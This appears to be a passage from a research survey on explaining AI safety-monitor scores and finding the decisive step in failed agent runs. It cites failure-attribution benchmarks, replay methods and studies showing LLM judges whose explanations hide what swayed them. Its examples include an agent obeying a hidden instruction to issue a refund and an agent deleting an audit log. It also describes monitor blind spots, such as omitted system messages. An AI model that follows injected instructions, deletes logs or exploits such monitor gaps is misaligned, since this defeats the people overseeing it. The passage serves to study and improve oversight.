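Under this measure, the most influential sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, such as the decision to go back and try again. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer, calculations seemed the most important. Both results are right because the two methods measure different things. The plan determines which calculation comes next, and the calculation then reveals the answer.

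Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured the change in later sentences. The results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because blocking measures direct effects, resampling includes indirect ones, and the estimates are noisy. But the correlation is too low for a reviewer to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

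### The decisive step of a failed run

A monitor may flag the step where harm appears even though the mistake came earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund, and then issues it. The harm appears in the refund call, but the agent decided to make it one step earlier. Removing spans from the transcript and rescoring it can't uncover this, because rescoring measures how the spans affect the monitor's score, not what made the agent act.

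Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. They collected failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the agent and step at fault. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best of three language-model methods found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

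Later methods do better. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many errors to "downstream contamination", the tendency of later steps to look worse than the step that began the failure. In one run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover, so the fault spreads through the transcript.

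Their method, SOAP, first gives every step a score based on how its activations differ from the usual pattern. It then raises the score of each step by a weighted average of the scores of later steps, with larger weights for those that pay more attention to it. The percentages of runs in which a method found the exact step were:

| Method | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, hand-built team | CORRECT-ERROR | TraceElephant, generated teams | TraceElephant, hand-built team |
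|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 14.8 | 6.9 | 28.4 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o with ErrorProbe | 38.6 | 21.8 | 59.5 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 | 61.8 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

ErrorProbe has one model propose a diagnosis and another verify it. SOAP is ahead in four of the five columns, but some of the test sets are small. The test set for the hand-built Who&When team, for example, has only 29 runs, so 34.5% is 10 runs. SOAP doesn't train on labels, but it needs some labelled runs to choose its settings.

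High accuracy can also come from quirks in how researchers built a test set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) finds that always naming the last step as the decisive one is right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service runs. The same rule would fail on Who&When, where the decisive step tends to lie near or before the middle. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a set in which researchers inserted errors and the agent wrote no reasoning after them. A rule that names the final step containing any reasoning is therefore right in 99.7% of cases.

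The labels may be wrong, because most come from someone reading the transcript and judging what would have happened otherwise. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that researchers should instead restore the agent to its state before the step, change only the part under suspicion, and let the agent continue. Some studies already do something like this. Who&When Pro, for example, has 12,326 labels from runs in which researchers replayed the beginning exactly and then inserted one error.

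Restoring a saved state can also introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the random-number generator's position, and including it removed every difference. The final results of the runs were the same in all cases, and the experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it's unclear how often such errors would change which step is blamed.

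Shah's method draws a new action for one step and lets the same model continue many times. This also redraws everything after that step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important because it gives the agent another chance at the decisive step. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The choice depends on the number of repetitions, because enough of them make even a tiny effect at a later step detectable.

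When a failure requires both of two mistakes, as in the email transcript, redrawing either step prevents it, so the two separate effects add up to about twice the total. In a simulation with a known answer, Shah's Shapley version gave 0.44 and 0.45 to the two mistakes and about 0 to an irrelevant third step. The scores summed to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91. The tests used only artificial models in which one or two steps matter, so they show that the calculation works but provide little evidence about real agents.

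*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether it leads to a successful repair. A small agent handles refunds, recalls and stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. When it fails, another model names one step and a replacement action. The program restores the state before that step and lets the agent finish from there ten times, five with the replacement and five with the original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, because the agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help.

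On 62 failures averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 current models raised the success rate by 51.3 points. The differences between models were not statistically significant, and five failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its success rate by 17.1 points, so naming the last step doesn't work as a shortcut here. But the test measures whether an intervention repairs a failure, and the researchers note that an effective intervention need not come at the earliest cause.

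In a second test, five models supervised live runs. They saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished failures but was the weakest live supervisor, with a gap of 14.5 points on the same runs. A model that explains flagged transcripts well may therefore be poor at preventing failures.

### Do the written reasons match the score?

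Language-model monitors usually produce an explanation along with the score. The explanation may not describe how the monitor reached that score, though reviewers may assume it does.

Na trained the same small language model in two ways, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. In a guard model that reasons first, generating the reasoning again changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. A probe on the model's activations estimated the probability of harm at about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and just before the verdict.

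Na concludes that the reasoning justifies a decision the model has already made. The repeated reasoning is weak evidence for this, since a model that finds the same good evidence every time would also reach the same verdict. The flat probe reading is stronger evidence, because it suggests the verdict was available before the model had written its reasons. Reasons that come after a decision can still be accurate, but the reviewer has no guarantee that they are.

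More direct evidence comes from changing something irrelevant and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers and explain why. The study attached false labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels. With 100 pairs of creative texts, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. On factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, and its explanations didn't mention the dates either.

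On factual questions, two other models mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of explanations, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current monitors. The same test can still be used on current monitors, since anyone who runs one can make the same kind of swap.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that labels also change the explanations that models give when they judge summaries. They propose that the model first write notes with quotations on each criterion, which the program locks, and then score the summaries using only those notes. In their tests, this made both the rankings and the explanations much less sensitive to irrelevant labels.

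The monitor in *Back to Basics* (2026) works in a similar way. One stage extracts suspicious passages, and another scores them against the user's task. The quoted passages are the ones the second stage scored, which an ordinary explanation can't guarantee, but the reviewer can't see what the first stage left out. Under the second stage's instructions, one malicious action is enough, and harmless work elsewhere doesn't excuse it. The score therefore behaves more like the highest span score than a sum, so the summary in the audit-log transcript should add almost nothing to it.

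Another test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor gets the model's answer and reasoning for one input and must predict its answer to a slightly different input. For a monitor, the equivalent is to remove the spans the explanation cites and check whether the score falls.

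Repeated evidence complicates this test. An explanation that cites only the deletion of the audit log is correct, but removing the deletion leaves the log-odds at +2 and the alarm still on. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured this problem in explanations of denied requests. In one case, an agency denies a family public housing because its assets are above the limit and because it owns a suitable home. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will deny the application again because the family still owns the home.

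Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models for decisions under seven sets of rules. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% were such that a person who acted on them would still have been denied. When several reasons applied, checking whether an explanation was correct predicted whether it would help no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). The strongest models gave useful explanations in 92% to 99% of these cases, and asking for every reason helped all the weaker models that had room to improve.

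The rule behind these results also applies to a flagged transcript. If several sets of spans would each be enough to raise the alarm, an edit must change at least one span in every set to clear it. An explanation that names one set is true, but changing only the spans it names can clear the alarm only if that set shares a span with each of the others.

### What the reviewer sees

Inspect Scout searches transcripts with a language model. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documents one of its functions, which numbers the messages and asks the model a question, such as whether the assistant refused a request. The model writes an explanation that cites messages by number, then gives its answer. The result contains the answer, the explanation and links to the cited messages. A user can also ask for a list of results, which suits transcripts with several separate problems.

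For each of the agent's steps, Shah's program shows the share of good and bad outcomes after resampling that step, and the estimated effect with a 95% confidence interval. It also shows the text the agent had at the decisive step. Bogdan and colleagues published a tool that graphs a model's reasoning, with arrows from each sentence to the later ones it influenced.

These displays suit different questions: which spans affect the score (response), what went wrong (fault), and what change would have made the transcript normal (repair).

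| Display | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map of a probe's token scores | Response | Later words carry evidence from earlier ones |
| Each span's score alone, next to the fall when it is removed | Response | Removal creates odd transcripts |
| Running log-odds beside the text | Fault, as a guide to where to start reading | Blames whichever of two conflicting spans comes later |
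| Outcomes after rerunning the agent from each step | Fault | Needs an exact copy of the agent's environment |
| Smallest set of spans whose removal clears the alarm | Repair of the score | Several sets may be equally small |
| Replacement action, tested by rerunning the agent | Repair of the agent's behaviour | May work without being the cause |
| Written reasons with links to messages | None by itself, but it speeds up reading | May omit what moved the score |

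The repair question needs two rows because a change that clears the alarm may not correct the agent's behavior. In the email transcript, deleting either the user's instruction or the email lowers the log-odds to −3, but only the email is something the agent should have done differently. For the audit log, the smallest removal that clears the alarm includes the agent's honest summary, which a reviewer should not want to discourage.

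Every display also depends on what the monitor received. By default, the scanner described by Meridian Labs leaves out system messages, the standing instructions an operator gives to an AI system. If the ban on emailing customers were in the system message, the monitor would receive only the email, score it at −3 and raise no alarm. Attributing that score would not reveal the problem, because attribution can only divide the score among the spans the monitor received.
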